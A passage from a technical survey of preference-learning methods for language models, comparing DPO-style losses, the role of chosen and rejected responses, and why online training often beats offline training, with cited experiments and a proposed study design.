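One difference that remained was between pairwise and pointwise losses. DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO are pairwise, so they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise and separately push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, the pairwise losses scored 19.0 to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a GPT model judges the responses, and the pointwise losses scored 13.5 to 17.3%. All eight scored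 far above the SFT model's 2.6%, and the pairwise losses averaged about 5 points more than the pointwise ones. A permutation test gives p = 0.014, the smallest value possible when eight methods are split into two groups of four.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Suppose the chosen response scores +5 and the rejected one +2. The model already ranks this pair correctly by a wide margin, so DPO gives it a weight of only σ(−3), or 0.05. A pointwise loss such as ASFT's still pushes the rejected response down with a weight of σ(2), or 0.88, because that response's score is above zero. That update changes how the model scores responses to this prompt in general and does little for pairs it still ranks incorrectly.

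On this account, the waste should matter little on easy tasks, where the model has capacity to spare, or on very hard ones, where neither kind of loss leaves enough. The groups did differ little on the summaries and with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. But the researchers labelled these tasks "easy" and "hard" after seeing the results, so a new task would be a better test.

The models all learned from stored pairs with unaltered labels, so the experiments can't show whether some losses tolerate label noise better. But they illustrate why researchers should compare a noise-resistant loss with a DPO baseline tuned just as carefully. With only 5 to 10% of the SFT data, about 10,000 to 20,000 examples, the models reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with the full set.

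### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

If most of the losses perform similarly, the gains may come from the preference pairs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that the rejected ones have limited influence. This appears to directly contradict the delta learning result, in which training on responses from weak models improved a stronger model as long as the chosen response was better than the rejected one. Both groups trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model.

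Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table shows results on UltraFeedback prompts, including those of a model trained only to imitate the best responses. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
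|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| More SFT on best responses | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 |

The AlpacaEval 2 results support the claim that the quality of chosen responses matters more than that of rejected ones. Replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best one raised the score by 10.7 points, while replacing a high-quality rejected response with the worst raised it by 2.9. Imitating the best responses, without any rejected ones, did almost as well as DPO. Rejected responses mattered more on IFEval and TruthfulQA. Imitation left the IFEval score roughly unchanged, while DPO raised it by 3 points. On TruthfulQA, about a third of DPO's gain disappeared without the rejected responses.

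A further experiment tried to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. When the gaps were similar, better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 and 8.7 points. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 and 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the gap matters less than the chosen response's quality, at least once the gap is reasonably wide.

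However, this experiment can't isolate the quality of the chosen response. Any experiment that raises the chosen score while keeping its gap over the rejected score constant must also raise the rejected score. In the comparison that gained 8.7 points, the average chosen score rose from −5.15 to −2.98 and the average rejected score from about −8.6 to −6.5, so the result strictly concerns pairs in which both responses are better.

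### What the formula for DPO's optimum implies

Pan and colleagues also derive the model that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_c and π_r:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ (π_c(y|x)/π_r(y|x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

They conclude from this that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can get. With β = 1 and rejected responses from the reference model, the formula does reduce to π_c, so the model can only match the chosen responses. But developers generally use a much smaller β. Suppose that every response is either good or bad, that 30% of the chosen responses are good, and that 20% of both the rejected responses and the reference model's own responses are good. With β = 1, the trained model writes good responses 30% of the time. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and the model writes good responses 98%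 of the time.

The formula therefore allows a model to become far better than the chosen responses, as delta learning claims, even when many labels are wrong. In this example, when a pair contains one good and one bad response, the bad one is labelled as chosen 37% of the time. Real training stops well short of the formula's optimum, and the example has only two possible responses, so it leaves out the many ways in which a response can be good or bad.

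One version of DPO does reduce to imitation. Pan and colleagues keep the chosen responses fixed and let the model in training write each rejected response. While margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the expected push against the model's own samples is zero:

Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

When the rejected responses are sampled from the model being trained, lowering their probability has no effect on average, so training only raises the probability of the chosen responses and penalises moving away from the reference model. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, a model trained this way scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for plain imitation. The result doesn't apply to delta learning, because its rejected responses come from a different, weaker model.

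### Does a quality threshold reconcile the two results?

Geng and colleagues found that stronger chosen responses added little to DPO's gains once the model that generated them was about as good as the model being trained. The gains levelled off even though the analysis used the best dataset for each generating model, which favours strong models because Qwen 2.5 72B had six smaller models to supply rejected responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B had only one. SFT helped only when the generating model was stronger than the one being trained, and its gains kept growing as the generating model improved. DPO with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B produced larger gains than SFT on responses from Qwen 2.5 72B.

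The two papers' results could be reconciled if better chosen responses help only until they match what the Tülu model can already write. For this to be the explanation, the lower-quality chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' experiments would have to be worse than the model's own. Checking this requires scoring the model's responses on the same scale as the chosen ones.

The threshold doesn't explain all the results, though. Using chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, Geng and colleagues' best recipe raised the trained model's score from 12.2 to 36.1, so DPO can take a model far beyond its chosen responses. Responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 7.2, raised it only to 15.8, which fits a threshold. But the 36.1 is close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues got from their best-over-worst pairs, and if the 3-billion-parameter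 model is good enough, it is unclear why selecting the best responses remained so valuable in the other experiments. Part of the answer may be that a reward model picks the best of five responses to each prompt, possibly in a style that AlpacaEval's judge also rates highly, whereas Geng and colleagues compared whole models by their average ability.

Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback labels that averaged separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness produced better DPO models than labels based on one overall rating (61.0 against 60.3). They judged that the quality of such labels mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses. A plausible reading of all three studies is that chosen responses need to be roughly as good as the student's own, and that the benefit of even better responses depends on which measure is used.

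### Why online training often wins

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training uses responses that the model generates as it learns. In the usual online setup, a reward model trained on the offline pairs supplies the new labels, so both approaches start from the same human judgements. Online training still tends to produce better models, and researchers have examined why more closely than any other question about the source of the gains.

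Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to remove the loss function as a confounder. They trained 770-million-parameter T5 models on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena data. They used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to relabel all the original pairs and judge the results. They compared models at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a method can look better just by moving the policy further from it.

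Online training was better at most distances and reached a higher peak on all four tasks. After the peak, both kinds of model got worse as the distance increased. The researchers had tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so uneven tuning should have favoured offline training. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

Online training may work better because it exposes the model to a wider variety of responses. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline model on them. Without the shuffle, the offline model would have repeated the online run exactly. Training on the shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Arena data. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs need only come from a recent version of the model.

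**Response quality.** To test whether the offline responses were too poor, the researchers had the finished online model write both responses in each pair and the golden model label them. Training on these much better responses barely improved on the SFT model. If the quality of chosen responses alone determined performance, this dataset should have been among the best. But the two responses in each pair were probably similar, and Pan and colleagues also expect DPO to learn little in that case.

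A model's accuracy at classifying preference pairs didn't predict how well it wrote. Offline models classified 60 to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online models stayed just below 50% but wrote better responses. None of the models could reliably rank two of its own responses. The separate preference model classified pairs more accurately than the offline model did, which could have given online training better guidance.

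Offline training might suffer because the contrastive loss lowers the probability of rejected responses. To test this, the researchers replaced the loss with plain imitation of the better response in each pair. The gap between online and offline training remained on most tasks, but this time shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage may matter more when the model only imitates.

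Increasing model size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly without closing it. With shuffled online data, the gap narrowed faster on two of three tasks.

A last experiment varied where the pairs came from. Pairing an SFT response with one from an early online checkpoint worked better than pairing responses from an early and a late checkpoint, although both sets had a clear contrast. Tang and colleagues conclude that offline data should resemble the starting model's outputs. Pan and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they used the model's own responses as the rejected ones in 10% of pairs. Here too, the gain depended on another factor, the quality of the chosen responses. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 4.9 points when they were good and by 1.9 when they were poor.

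The study used small models of an older type and took its test prompts from the training set. It therefore shows that online training improves responses to prompts seen in training, but not whether the advantage extends to new ones.

### A judge may be easier to learn than a writer

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, 2025) doubt that a model's own samples have value in themselves. A reward model trained on a set of pairs can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs do, and sampling new responses adds no human judgements. They prove that if the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same reward functions, and training finds the optimum, RLHF and offline training produce the same model.

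Their experiments contradict that prediction. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO for both the online and the offline versions. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became the new preference pair. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO with the same number of training steps. It also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

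The comparison still changes several things at once. The online pairs come from the model itself, but they are also the best and worst of 25 summaries, so their chosen responses are probably better than those in the stored pairs, and the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses is probably wider. A control with two randomly selected summaries would have separated these effects.

Swamy and colleagues consider other explanations. Weak regularisation in offline training can't account for the result, because the online and offline versions used the same kind of penalty. Extra computation might make the solution easier to find, even if it adds no information to the original data. But adding new prompts, which almost tripled the online data, hardly changed the win rate.

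They also tested whether reward models benefit more from varied data by replacing the human dataset with pairs written entirely by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. One round of online DPO from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO, although a round starting from the offline model still improved it. The tie in the first round fits Tang and colleagues' explanation well, because the offline pairs were now the model's own samples too.

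In further tests, separate reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward even on held-out pairs from the training distribution. Swamy and colleagues propose that a good reward model is a simpler function than a good language model, and that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. RLHF first learns a simple reward model and then searches only for language models that score well under it, whereas offline DPO has to search all possible language models, including many that no simple reward model would score highly.

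A small example shows why the writer's task can be harder. Suppose a response has two words and β is 1. A response that starts with A earns a reward of 2 if it ends well and 0 if it ends badly, and a response that starts with B always earns 1. A reward model needs to learn only those three numbers. The language model has to choose the first word before it knows the ending, so it needs the value of each beginning:

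value = β log(average of e^(reward/β) over the reference model's endings)

If the reference model ends well half the time after A, the value of A is 1.43 and A is the better start. If it ends well only 10% of the time, the value is 0.49 and B is better. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the language model has to learn a different preference in each. Over hundreds of tokens, these values can become far more complicated than the reward.

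If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In the first, the summaries were two words long, which left little to plan, and a round of online DPO improved the offline model by about 1 point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written one. To judge well, a model would have to know the human summary, and then it could copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement on this task.

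These predictions could have failed, but their success has other possible explanations. A reward model without access to the human summary probably estimates overlap with it poorly, and a poor reward model would make online training useless regardless of the relative difficulty of writing. Two-word summaries also leave less room for 25 samples to differ. In another test, on ordinary summaries, online DPO kept a lead of 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of training data. Their account predicts that the lead should disappear with enough data, but the dataset was apparently too small to show this.

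The route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues is evidence against part of this account, but it concerns how well a DPO model judges responses. Swamy and colleagues mainly try to explain how well the model writes them, so both groups could be partly right.

### When each method should win

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a network can't represent the right answer. It assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Under these assumptions, the outcome depends on which of the two networks is too limited.

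| Reward model can represent the true reward | Language model can represent the best policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Either; a tie if both can represent the same rewards |

The second row is closest to Swamy and colleagues' view. A limited language model has to make compromises. DPO makes those that best predict the labels, including labels on responses that the finished model would rarely write, while RLHF with an accurate reward model makes those that lose the least reward. Online DPO doesn't necessarily close the gap with RLHF, even with fresh labels that follow the true preferences. In the last row, however, online DPO can beat both other methods if the two networks have the same limits.

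Limited data can produce a gap between reward modelling and DPO even when both networks are adequate. Suppose only k of d features affect the true reward. After n preference pairs, a reward model that exploits this has an error of order k log(d)/n, while DPO's error is of order d/n because the value of each partial response depends on many more features than the reward does. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2 to 7.5% of features matter in a real reward model. With d = 4,096, and ignoring constants, DPO's error would be 1.6 to 2.9 times the reward model's.

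That factor applies to a method that searches for the best set of k features, which is impractical for large d. A practical alternative has a guaranteed error of order √(k log(d)/n). The lower limit on DPO's error holds only for datasets of roughly d² pairs or more, about 17 million here. At that size, the practical method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method, so the theorem supports the general idea more than it predicts the size of any real gap.

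Shi and colleagues tested the main cases with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using another model's scores as the true reward. They froze half of the layers to weaken the language model, and most of the network to weaken the reward model. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the language model was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward was clearest with the least data.

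Their account makes sense of some conflicting results. They suggest that DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments because the reward model was weak, and that PPO won in Ivison and colleagues' experiments because the reward model was good. But almost any outcome fits the account if one decides afterwards which network was the weak one. Ivison and colleagues' comparison of reward models is a better test, because it varied nothing else. PPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback grew from 1.2 to 1.8 points with the larger reward model, which is consistent with the account but a small change for a network five times the size.

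### What a convincing study would have to control

Online training changes three things at once, so a study would have to vary each separately to explain the online advantage. The responses can come from the model in training or from other models. Researchers can pair responses at random or pair the best of many with the worst. The labels can come from the original annotators or from a reward model trained on their judgements. The comparisons in this section cover only a few of the eight possible combinations.

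Every combination would need the same number of preference pairs, training steps, and attempts at tuning β and the learning rate. The researchers would compare models on prompts outside the training set, both at equal KL divergence and at their best checkpoints. They would also need to correct for response length and use a judge unrelated to the reward model. They should test at least two model families, because random rewards improved Qwen models on mathematics far more than other models, and some benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen's training data.

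Repeating runs with different seeds would probably take the most compute. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds per combination. When Cho and colleagues retrained DPO on UltraFeedback, s was about 3 points. With that s, detecting the 6-point interaction in the invented table at two standard errors takes about 4 seeds for each of the four combinations, or 16 runs. A 1-point interaction, about the size of the one between PPO and UltraFeedback, would take about 144 seeds per combination, although benchmark averages probably vary less between seeds than win rates do.

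None of the comparisons of online and offline training in this section varied the share of wrong labels. Running each of the eight combinations at flip rates of 0% and 30% would test two opposing predictions. The online advantage should grow with the flip rate if the reward model averages out random errors better than DPO does, but shrink if online training exploits errors the reward model has learned. Repeating the runs with errors that favour longer answers would show whether online training also amplifies a consistent bias in the labels.
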